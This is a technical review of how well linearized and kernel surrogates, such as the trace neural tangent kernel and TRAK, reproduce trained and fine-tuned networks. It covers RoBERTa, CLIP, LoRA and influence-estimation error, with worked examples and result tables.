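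A network with several classes has a separate gradient for each class's score. For each pair of inputs, the full kernel therefore has an entry for every pair of classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so its full kernel has 250 billion entries. Engel and colleagues add up only the products between gradients for the same class, which reduces the number of entries to 2.5 billion. They then divide by the lengths of the two inputs' combined gradients, so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. They call the result the *trace neural tangent kernel*.

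They measure output fidelity as Kendall's rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class of each test input. This is the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives three images probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for their correct classes, and a surrogate gives them 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95. Both models classify all three images correctly, but they agree on the order of only one pair out of three, so the correlation is −0.33.

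Engel and colleagues report these results for the trace kernel:

| Network and data | Network's test accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (percentage points) | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two-class MNIST | 99.64% | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, two-class MNIST | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, two-class CIFAR | 94.94% | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, two-class Fashion-MNIST | 97.95% | −2.2 | 0.882 |
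| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91% | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

BERT-base is a language model, and CoLA is the task of classifying sentences as grammatical or not. Engel and colleagues started from pretrained BERT weights, so the network in this row was not trained from scratch.

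If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.70 means that the two models order 85% of pairs the same way, and 0.88 means 94%. Engel and colleagues call this high faithfulness. The figures are far above chance, but it is hard to say how good they are, because two accurate classifiers will tend to be less sure about the same blurred photographs even if neither approximates the other. The correlation between two networks trained separately on the same data would be a useful baseline, but the main results don't include it. On the other hand, the correlation may understate the agreement that matters in practice, because swapping two inputs with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 counts as much as swapping two with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

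A high correlation doesn't guarantee the same labels either. On a two-class task, suppose the network gives the correct classes of three inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the surrogate gives them 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. The correlation is 1, but the models disagree on every label. Engel and colleagues correct for differences in scale by fitting a curve that converts the surrogate's outputs into the network's. A surrogate that needs this correction ranks the outputs well but doesn't reproduce their values.

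### What normalization and projection change

The most revealing results come from comparing different kernels for the same trained network. The kernels in the last two rows are computed from the activity of hidden units, without gradients.

| Kernel | Correlation, ResNet18 | Accuracy difference, ResNet18 | Correlation, BERT-base | Accuracy difference, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel, normalized | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.809 | +0.1 |
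| Trace kernel, not normalized | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Trace kernel, normalized and projected | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.800 | +0.1 |
| Gradient of the summed class scores, normalized and projected | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.72 | +0.5 |
| Hidden units from several layers | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.65 | −0.3 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.52 | −0.1 |

For ResNet18, every surrogate comes within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, but the correlations range from 0.407 to 0.776. The six kernels would look almost equally good if compared only on accuracy.

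A short calculation shows how normalization can change the correlation so much with little effect on accuracy. Write n(x) for the length of x's combined gradients. With the normalized kernel, a class's score before the bias is

(1/n(x)) · Σ (w_c,i/n(xᵢ)) · K(x, xᵢ).

The coefficients can absorb n(xᵢ), since it depends only on the training example. The factor 1/n(x) scales all class scores for x equally, so it can't change which score is highest. But it does change the surrogate's confidence on x relative to other inputs, which the rank correlation measures. Normalization may also make the coefficients easier to fit, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

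The projected version multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to 10,240 numbers before computing the kernel. For ResNet18, this lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.737, and cut the computing time from 389 hours to a little over one. For BERT-base, the correlation barely changed, and the time fell from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes. Engel and colleagues adapted the technique from TRAK, but their results don't directly measure the fidelity of TRAK's surrogate, because TRAK does not normalize its gradients, takes them from the log-odds of the correct class, and includes an inverse matrix and offsets.

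Fidelity was lower on a network trained with tampered data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class, so the network learned to associate the square with that class. On test images with the square, the correlation for the normalized trace kernel was 0.569. Without normalization, the correlation was 0.125, although the surrogate's accuracy was within 0.13 percentage points of the network's.

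Engel and colleagues also measure how often the two models make the same mistakes. For BERT-base, the kernel from the last hidden layer had the highest rate of shared mistakes, at 0.91, but nearly the lowest rank correlation, at 0.52. The normalized trace kernel had a shared-mistake rate of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.809. A claim that a surrogate is faithful therefore needs to specify which outputs it reproduces.

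### Why accuracy cannot stand in for fidelity

An accurate refit doesn't show that the network works like a linear model in its tangent features, because quite different features can do about as well. Long also fitted support vector machines to the activity of the last hidden layer. In most cases, these were nearly as accurate as the support vector machines that used the after kernel. This was true even for fully connected networks on the digits, where similarities between images under the after kernel did not match well with those computed from the last hidden layer.

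Vyas and colleagues trained a model that keeps only the second-order term of the Taylor expansion around the final weights, ½ · (θ − θ*)ᵀ∇²f(x; θ*)(θ − θ*). This model contains no tangent features, yet when they trained it on the same data as the network, its accuracy was also very close to the network's. Matching accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network behaves like its first-order term, since the same argument would show that it behaves like its second-order term alone.

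If a refit makes mistakes on 1% of test images and the network on 2%, the two must disagree on at least 1% of them, whereas equal error rates set no such minimum. The correlations that Engel and colleagues report give some evidence of whether the models agree on individual inputs, because they depend on what each model does with each input.

Those correlations describe one trained network and its original training data. In the earlier uvx example, even an exact match on that network and data did not give the right influences.

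## Are fine-tuned networks closer to their linear approximations?

A fine-tuned network is likely to stay closer to its linear approximation than a network trained from scratch. The kernel changes fastest early in training, and that stage is over before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning also usually takes few steps at a low learning rate, so the weights move less, and the bound on the linear approximation's error shrinks with the square of the distance they move. Finally, retraining on altered data starts from the same pretrained weights, so it is likely to end closer to the original run's final weights than retraining from new random weights would.

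However, whether a change in the weights is small enough for the linear approximation to hold depends on the curvature around the pretrained weights, and the width theorems give no value for that curvature. A classifier may also need a new output layer for its labels, and if that layer starts with random weights, it must be trained from scratch.

### Why a good start helps

Malladi and colleagues make the argument precise for language models. The size of a gradient step depends on χ, the rate at which the loss changes with the output. If the pretrained model is already nearly right, χ is small and the weights hardly move. The linear approximation also has a smaller relative error when the output needs to change less, as with the output scaling of Chizat and colleagues.

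Malladi and colleagues call a task *natural* if χ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained network grows infinitely wide. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task shows *kernel behaviour* in that limit, meaning that it satisfies both linearization and fixed features, their two conditions for lazy training. Unlike Jacot and colleagues' theorem, theirs allows the network to have learned features during pretraining.

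The theorem assumes that a wide enough model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning, but there is little direct evidence for this. Malladi and colleagues compared the average χ of RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight language model trained to fill in missing words, with that of RoBERTa-large. The larger model had a lower χ on four of the nine tasks, the same χ on two and a higher χ on three. RoBERTa-large is deeper as well as wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

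### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, eight with single sentences and six with sentence pairs. They mostly used 16 or 64 training examples per label and repeated each experiment on five random draws of the examples. They turned every task into filling in a blank so that they didn't have to add a new output layer. For a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

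They counted the kernel as solving a task if a classifier built on the pretrained kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They counted the features as fixed if the kernel's entries changed by less than twice their size on average. For linearization, they used the earlier test, in which the linearized model must achieve at least half of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning. By these standards, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight of those.

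The table gives test accuracies with 64 examples per label. SST-2, SST-5, MR and CR are sentiment tasks. MNLI, SNLI and QNLI are *entailment* tasks, which ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The share of the gain is calculated from the accuracies.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of gain kept by linearizing | Kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
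| SST-2 | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% | 89.1% |
| SST-5 | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% | 49.1% |
| MR | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% | 85.6% |
| CR | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 104% | 93.9% |
| MNLI | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% | 60.8% |
| SNLI | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% | 64.1% |
| QNLI | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% | 65.4% |

Linearization works well for the three sentiment tasks with two labels and poorly for entailment. With 16 examples per label, the linearized models reached 43.6% accuracy on MNLI and 47.2% on SNLI, worse than the pretrained model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 56.8% on MNLI and 64.6% on SNLI.

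A kernel can classify well even when the linear approximation does not fully reproduce fine-tuning. On SST-5, the kernel matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but putting the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation lost about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. The pretrained gradients were good features for the task, but fine-tuning did not simply fit a linear model to them.

The threshold of 2 for fixed features is generous, since an entry that doubles has a relative change of only 1. It also fails to separate tasks where linearization works from tasks where it doesn't. The average change was far below 2 on both SST-2 (0.34) and SNLI (0.62), but the linearized model kept 93% of the gain on SST-2 and 26% on SNLI.

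When the number of examples per label rose from 16 to 512, the fine-tuned model's lead over the kernel grew on nine tasks and shrank on five. The lead grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and shrank from 24.3 to 9.0 points on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type.

For the same model and task, whether fine-tuning is close to linear can also depend on the learning rate. On AG News, which sorts articles by topic, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could also have solved it, but they chose the learning rate that gave the most accurate run, which was larger and led to more complex dynamics.

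### Prompts and entailment

The added words, or *prompt*, made a large difference to the kernel. Standard fine-tuning instead adds a new output layer. Malladi and colleagues gave it a favourable start by fitting that layer first, with the rest of the network frozen. This table again uses 64 examples per label, but with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

| Task | Fine-tuned, with prompt | Kernel, with prompt | Fine-tuned, standard | Kernel, standard |
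|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| MR | 85.8% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 73.6% |
| CR | 94.3% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| QNLI | 72.8% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 54.4% |
| TREC | 93.2% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 81.9% |

The prompt has to make sense, however. The TREC prompt was just a blank and a colon before the question, and the kernel did better without it. In another experiment, with 16 examples per label, Malladi and colleagues cut the SST-2 prompt down to the blank alone. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%, but the kernel's fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. Good accuracy after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the linear approximation is good.

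Awkward prompts may also explain some of the failures on entailment. For MNLI and SNLI, the model had to put "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences, and "Maybe" often made the result ungrammatical. But the entailment results don't fit the theory neatly. On MNLI and SNLI, the pretrained model was well above the one-in-three accuracy of guessing, yet the kernel did badly. On QNLI and another entailment task, RTE, the pretrained model was close to guessing, but the kernel could solve both tasks. Accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable guide to whether fine-tuning will be linear, and Malladi and colleagues say the results suggest "a deeper mystery".

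### The kernel for Adam

The ordinary tangent kernel describes training by plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Malladi and colleagues approximate the early stage of Adam by sign gradient descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount η. Under this rule, a step on the example x′ changes the output on x by

−η · sign(χ) · ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

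This similarity is no longer symmetric. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for x and (3, 0.1) for x′. The ordinary kernel entry is 3.1 in both directions. When the step uses only the signs of the gradient, the entry is 2 for the effect of a step on x′ on the output for x, and 3.1 for the effect of a step on x on the output for x′.

TRAK uses ordinary inner products, whichever optimizer trained the network. This is harmless if the surrogate's loss has a single minimum, because every optimizer that converges reaches it. But a fine-tuned language model usually has far more weights than fine-tuning examples, so many settings of the weights may fit the data, and the optimizer influences which one training reaches. The sign rule covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

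### Pretrained weights or fine-tuned weights?

All of these tests expand around the pretrained weights, θ₀, while TRAK expands around the fine-tuned weights, θ*. Let θ′ be the weights that fine-tuning would have reached without a certain example. The two expansions predict that removing the example changes the output on x by

∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ′ − θ*) and ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ′ − θ*).

When θ′ is very close to θ*, the second prediction is accurate for any smooth network. The first prediction's error is the change in the gradient during fine-tuning, multiplied by θ′ − θ*. As θ′ approaches θ*, this error shrinks only in proportion to the influence, so the relative error remains.

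Suppose a model has one weight w and output e^w, and fine-tuning moves w from 0 to 0.5. The output rises from 1 to 1.649. The linear approximation around the pretrained weight gives 1.5, which captures 77% of the change, so it would meet the standard of keeping half the gain. Now suppose that removing one example would have left w at 0.49.

| Prediction | Change in output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.01641 | |
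| Expansion around the pretrained weight | −0.01000 | 39% too small |
| Expansion around the fine-tuned weight | −0.01649 | 0.5% too large |

A network can therefore be far from linear over the whole of fine-tuning but close to linear over the short distance that matters for a single deletion. The failures of linearization on entailment tasks do not show that TRAK would fail on them. Park and colleagues evaluated TRAK on BERT models fine-tuned for QNLI, a task where linearizing RoBERTa around its pretrained weights worked poorly. A good result for TRAK would not contradict that finding or show that fine-tuning had been linear from the start.

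Conversely, kernel behaviour supports TRAK if it holds closely. The gradients would then be nearly the same at θ₀, θ* and θ′, so the surrogate would have the right features for both the test input and the training examples that determine θ′. The table above takes θ′ as given, but TRAK has to predict it, and that prediction can be wrong even for a tiny deletion if the features of the training examples change. Keeping half the accuracy gain is much too weak a condition to rule this out.

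TRAK's formula can be inaccurate even for an exactly linear model if fine-tuning stops early, because it assumes that θ* is a minimum of the loss. Suppose the output is a single weight θ that starts at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the targets are 1, 2 and 3. Gradient flow for a time of 1/3 brings θ to 1.264, short of the minimum at 2. If we remove the target 3 and train for the same time, θ reaches 0.730, so the true influence of that target is 0.534. The full Newton formula gives 0.868, which is 62% too large, because it doesn't account for the starting point, which affects the final weight more in shorter runs.

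### Training the linear model directly

A researcher can also fine-tune the linearized network itself. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) did this in *LQF* with ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The median test error was 47% higher with plain linearization than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 71% higher when only the last layer was retrained.

Linear quadratic fine-tuning makes three changes. It replaces the usual classification loss with squared error, because the output of a linear model with tens of millions of weights can grow so large that the usual loss saturates. It also replaces ReLU units with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small signal for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU unit that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, and in a linearized network that gradient never changes, so the unit can't learn. Finally, the method rescales the training steps using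 an estimate of the loss's curvature.

The rescaling is necessary because training can't improve the curvature of a linear model's loss. Achille and colleagues found that in a non-linear network, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss fell from 1,482 to 180 during training. A lower ratio makes training easier. The drop suggests that the network moved well away from its initial linearization, though the curvature of the usual loss can also change because the predicted probabilities change.

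Together, the changes cut the median increase in error to 12%. The table shows test errors on some of the datasets. The last five rows are in order of increasing distance from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear quadratic fine-tuning | Plain linearization | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| MIT-67 | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
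| Stanford Dogs | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
| Aircrafts | 14.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 47.3% |

For tasks close to ImageNet, the linear model did about as well as the network or better. For aircraft and cars, its error was more than twice the network's, presumably because the pretrained features do not capture the details that distinguish one model of car from another. The linear model also tended to do better than ordinary fine-tuning with only a few training images per class.

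These comparisons measure the accuracy of separately trained models, so they don't show that an ordinary fine-tuned network behaves like the linear one. But the linear model makes attribution much easier. With squared error and a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, its loss has a single minimum, and a formula gives the effect of removing a training example. Achille and colleagues ranked training images by this estimated effect. Removing the top-ranked images reduced test accuracy faster than removing the bottom-ranked ones. However, the scores apply to the linear model, so someone who has already deployed an ordinary fine-tuned network would have to replace it with a linear one to use them.

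### Two different answers for CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ran both kinds of test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight image tasks, including recognizing cars, textures, handwritten digits and traffic signs. When they put the fine-tuned weights into the linear expansion around the pretrained weights, it was much less accurate than the fine-tuned network at every size. They conclude that CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime.

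But training the linear expansion directly gave accuracy close to the fine-tuned network's in most cases. Ordinary fine-tuning had used the network's non-linearity even though the pretrained tangent features were good enough for the tasks.

The linear model needed pretraining to perform well. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started the smallest model from random weights, linear training reached an average accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training. This supports the idea that pretraining forms features a linear model can use, though pretraining doesn't ensure that fine-tuning is linear.

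They also added the weight changes from all eight tasks together to make one model for all of them. For the smallest model, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. The linear approximation with the same kind of weight changes reached 57.1%, which is 38% of that gain. For the largest model, the approximation kept 52% of the gain. Larger models may therefore be somewhat closer to linear, but adding eight changes moves the weights farther, and in a different direction, than fine-tuning on one task.

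According to *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, linearized models are less expressive during training and take more computation to run, so the paper tries to train an ordinary non-linear model to behave linearly instead.

### A penalty on leaving the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, object that earlier uses of linearized fine-tuning often assumed the model would stay near its pretrained weights, without measuring how good the approximation was. They propose adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss to help keep the weights θ near their pretrained values θ₀.

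For squared error, they prove that the distance from the pretrained weights after a training time t is at most

C · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

The constant C grows with the error of the pretrained model and with how steeply its outputs depend on the weights. Without a penalty, the bound becomes C · t and keeps growing as training continues. With λ = 0.5, it never exceeds 2C. The result assumes the network stays in a region where its outputs do not depend too steeply on the weights.

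Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the gap between the network's outputs and the linear model's is less reassuring. It grows with the square of the training time without a penalty, and eventually in proportion to the training time with one, which is slower but still unlimited. For a network that is already exactly linear in its weights, the bound is zero without the penalty and positive with it, even though there would be no gap if both models shared the penalty. The theorem therefore explains how a penalty can help over long training runs, but doesn't establish that the gap is small for a particular language model. The researchers also note that too strong a penalty can hurt performance, because the model can't move far enough to learn the task.

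### Low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune large language models with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. One starts with random entries and the other with zeros, so the correction is zero at first.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, then LoRA does too, with nearly the same kernel, as long as the thin matrices are not too thin. At the start of training, the gradient for the matrix of zeros is the full gradient for W multiplied by the random matrix. This multiplication is a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products between gradients, so the kernel barely changes. The theorem does not imply that LoRA shows kernel behaviour on tasks where full fine-tuning does not.

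LoRA also adds some curvature because its correction is a product. Suppose the output is w + ba, where w is frozen, b starts at 1 and a starts at 0. The output is linear in w, but not in a and b together. The table shows what happens when gradient flow raises the output by a small or a large amount.

| Required rise in output | a after training | b after training | Rise predicted by linearizing at the start | Kernel (1 at the start) |
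|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 1.005 | 0.0995 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 2.24 |

For a small rise, the linear approximation is nearly exact. For a large one, the kernel more than doubles.

LoRA also weakens the argument that every retraining run starts from the same point. The runs share W, but they start with different random matrices unless the researcher fixes the seed. Two runs can then compute the same function with quite different weights, as with swapped hidden units, because doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged.

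*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) states that empirical observations show network dynamics remaining in the kernel regime in practical fine-tuning. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) states more cautiously that earlier work supports the linear approximation empirically for pretrained language models. The results for RoBERTa and CLIP don't support either claim as a general rule, because fine-tuning was clearly non-linear on several language tasks and for every size of CLIP.

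### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

If fine-tuning is linear around the pretrained weights, the fine-tuned model is a kernel machine with an offset. Its output on x is f(x; θ₀) plus a weighted sum of the similarities, under a kernel K, between x and the fine-tuning examples. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use this formula for linearized CLIP. The sum includes no pretraining examples. The pretraining data determine f(x; θ₀) and K, which are both fixed in the linear model.

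On SST-2, RoBERTa-base classified 79.0% of the test sentences correctly before fine-tuning and 89.3% after fine-tuning on 64 examples of each label. A linear model of fine-tuning can help explain how those 128 examples changed the outputs. The model's existing ability is in the fixed term, which the formula cannot divide among the pretraining documents.

Exact linearity in fine-tuning would not help predict the effect of removing a pretraining document. Suppose pretraining sets a weight u to 2, and fine-tuning then trains only a second weight, v. The output is uv on the fine-tuning input and u²v on a test input. With a fine-tuning target of 6, v ends at 3 and the test output is 12. If u would have been 1.5 without a certain pretraining document, fine-tuning would have set v to 4 and the test output would have been 9. The model is exactly linear in v during both fine-tuning runs, but the first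 run contains no information about how the document changes u.

TRAK's derivation does not apply to the pretraining examples of a fine-tuned model, even though one can compute their gradients at the fine-tuned weights and put them into the formula. Park and colleagues define the training set as the examples whose total loss the final weights minimize, which for a fine-tuned model means the fine-tuning set. To predict the effect of removing a pretraining document, a surrogate would have to account for how the removal changes pretraining, where the features form, and then how fine-tuning proceeds from a different starting point.

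The distinction also affects how to interpret the scores of fine-tuning examples. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, to trace facts to the examples used in fine-tuning. If the model had already learned a fact in pretraining, removing the fine-tuning example that states it might hardly change the output. A score near zero would then be correct, even though the example states the fact.

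## How much error does linearization add to a single example's influence?

Tong and colleagues found that the linearization error can be of the same order of magnitude as a single example's influence, even though removing one example from a large training set usually moves the weights very little. Their theorem gives only an upper bound of that order, but in their simulations the error was that large.

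As the shift in the weights gets smaller, the surrogate's error in the output at the retrained weights becomes negligible compared with the influence, but its error in predicting those weights does not necessarily become negligible.

### How large each error is

Tong and colleagues assume that the labels follow the model's probabilities at some true weight vector, whose length is B. They scale the inputs down as B grows, which keeps the outputs at an ordinary size, and assume that B² grows more slowly than n, the number of training examples.

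They study an example's influence on the output for that same example and, at the other extreme, on the output for an independent input. They separate the error due to linearization from the errors due to the Newton step (which they call approximate leave-one-out) and to randomly projecting d weights to k numbers. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Same example | Independent input |
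|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Linearization error, at most | B²/n | B/n |
| Newton-step error, at most | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) · (k/d) | (B/n) · √(k/d) |

With 10,000 examples, the Newton step's error is about a hundredth of the influence, up to a constant. Tong and colleagues tested the Newton step alone on binary logistic regression and Poisson regression, where the output is already linear in the weights, and its estimates were nearly identical to the true influences.

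### The missing curvature

To first order, removing example i moves the weights by H⁻¹ℓ′ᵢgᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the total training loss. The surrogate has the right ℓ′ᵢ and gᵢ but the wrong H. The full Hessian is

H = Σ ℓ″ⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ + Σ ℓ′ⱼ ∇²f(xⱼ; θ*),

where ℓ″ⱼ is the second derivative of example j's loss with respect to its output. The second sum is the term that the surrogate omits. Each sum has one term per training example, so both can grow in proportion to n. More data then does nothing to reduce the relative error.

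The earlier one-weight example with curvatures of 6 and 5 shows this if we make N copies of each training example. N examples have output θ and target 2, and the other N have output θ² and target 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is

N(θ − 2) + 2Nθ(θ² − 0.5) = 2N(θ³ − 1),

so training ends at θ = 1. The first sum in the Hessian is N + 4N = 5N. The second adds N, because each example with output θ² has ℓ′ = 0.5 and a second derivative of 2. The table shows how far θ falls after the removal of one example with target 2.

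| N | True fall in θ | Surrogate's fall in θ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01725 | 0.02041 | 18.3% |
| 100 | 0.001672 | 0.002004 | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001667 | 0.0002000 | 20.0% |

The overstatement approaches 20% as N grows, while the error from linearizing the output approaches zero. For a test input with output θ² and N = 1,000, linearizing the output around θ = 1 causes an error of about 0.008% of the true change if we use the correct retrained weight.

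The appendix proof in Tong and colleagues' paper gives a different reason for the size of the bound. It adds together the sizes of the true influence, the linearized influence and some smaller terms. Both influences have the same order, so the bound does too. This argument can't show that the error is large, since it would give the same bound for an exactly linear model, whose error is zero. The evidence for a large error comes from simulations with three labels, where the error grew and shrank at about the same rate as the influence.

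However, the proof's formulas do show the missing curvature. The formula for the true shift in the weights contains the full second derivative of the loss, while the formula for the surrogate's shift contains only the terms ℓ″ⱼgⱼgⱼᵀ.

### When the missing term disappears

A perfect fit to the training data removes the second sum. If the loss is half the squared error, the fit leaves the first sum intact because ℓ″ is always 1.

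With the logistic loss, fitting the examples closely needn't make the second sum small compared with the first. If the model gives the correct label probability p, ℓ′ is −(1 − p) and ℓ″ is p(1 − p), so both approach zero together as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, they are −0.01 and 0.0099.

Suppose N training examples all have output θ², and training adds weight decay of N(λ/2)θ² to the total loss. We can compare two choices of the per-example loss ℓ, squared error with a target of 5 and logistic loss with every label equal to 1. With either loss, training ends where |ℓ′| = λ/2. The surrogate keeps the weight decay but omits the second sum, which is negative here, so the surrogate's curvature is too high.

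| Loss | Size of ℓ′ after training | Excess curvature in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.10% |
| Squared error | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
| Logistic | 0.01 | 11% |
| Logistic | 0.0001 | 5.4% |

Making ℓ′ a hundred times smaller reduces the linearization error by a factor of 100 for squared loss, but only by half for logistic loss. Even that halving comes from the larger gradient at the new weights, which increases the first sum.

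Terms in the second sum can also cancel across examples. Suppose a two-label model gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 on a certain type of input, and 70% of those inputs have label 1. Then ℓ′ is −0.3 for 70% of them and 0.7 for the rest, which averages to zero. If a model of fixed size is right about the probabilities in this way, the second sum becomes small compared with the first as the data set grows.

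Tong and colleagues assume that the model is right in this sense. For an output that depends only on the input, such as a two-label logit, the missing curvature should therefore matter less as the amount of data grows, and their bound is probably too pessimistic. The error persists only if the model is systematically wrong, as in the example with N copies, or if the cancellation fails for the chosen output.

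### Three labels

With more than two labels, TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct label as its output, and the cancellation fails. The slope ℓ′ is then −(1 − p) for every example, which is never positive. If the class scores are linear in the weights, the second derivative of the log-odds is also never positive in any direction. The second sum can therefore only add curvature, so the surrogate, which omits it, tends to overstate influences.

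Suppose a model gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. The true curvature of the loss with respect to the first label's score is 2/9, whichever label is correct. The surrogate's curvature is 2/9 if the first label is correct and 1/18 if another one is. If the labels are equally common, the surrogate's curvature averages 1/9, half the true value, which makes influences about twice as large as they should be. The same calculation gives no error for two labels and a factor of nine for ten labels.

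Tong and colleagues simulated a three-label problem with 100 input features and 200 weights, drawing the labels from the model. They removed 100 training examples one at a time and measured each example's influence on its own output and on the outputs for ten independent inputs. The table gives percentiles of the sizes of these influences. The last column divides the 5th percentile for the example's own output by the 95th percentile for independent inputs, so a value above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap.

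| Quantity | Same example, 5th percentile | Same example, 95th percentile | Independent input, 95th percentile | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.607 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearized influence | 0.180 | 1.088 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Newton step | 0.180 | 1.086 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.755 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.480 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
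| Projected, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.240 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The linearized percentiles are 1.6 to 1.8 times the true ones. The missing curvature would produce a factor somewhat below two if the model's probabilities were moderately uneven.

### Why strong and weak influences stay apart

Linearization nearly doubled the influences in this simulation, but it reduced the separation ratio only from 1.66 to 1.49. The two groups remain separated because they differ in the similarity g(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. This is a weighted sum of squares when x is the training example itself, so nothing cancels, whereas positive and negative terms mostly cancel when x is independent.

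For example, take a vector with 100 entries, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Its inner product with itself is 1, while its inner product with another random vector of this kind is typically about 0.1 in size. B in the theorem corresponds to this factor of ten. Using a wrong curvature that is within a constant factor of the true one changes the weights in the sum but doesn't prevent the cancellation.

Tong and colleagues prove that the linearized influence of an example on its own output is at least of order B²/n, provided that no training example has a tiny gradient or a tiny ℓ′. An example that the model classifies very confidently has a tiny ℓ′, so it may have little influence even on its own output.

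Most test inputs are partly correlated with a training example. If an input has correlation α with a training input, the influence and its errors both shrink by a factor of about α, as long as the correlation is strong enough to distinguish the input from an independent one. The surrogate can therefore be used to separate a very influential example from an almost irrelevant one, but it may rank two examples of similar influence in the wrong order.

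Projection reduces the separation more. It multiplies an example's score for its own output by about k/d, but its score for an independent input by only about √(k/d), so the separation ratio also falls by a factor of about √(k/d). Starting from 1.49, this rule predicts ratios of 1.05, 0.75 and 0.47 for k = 100, 50 and 20, close to the 1.11, 0.89 and 0.42 in the table. With k = 150 or 100, the projected scores are closer in size to the true influences than the linearized scores are, but only because the shrinkage offsets the overstatement, and they separate the two groups less well.

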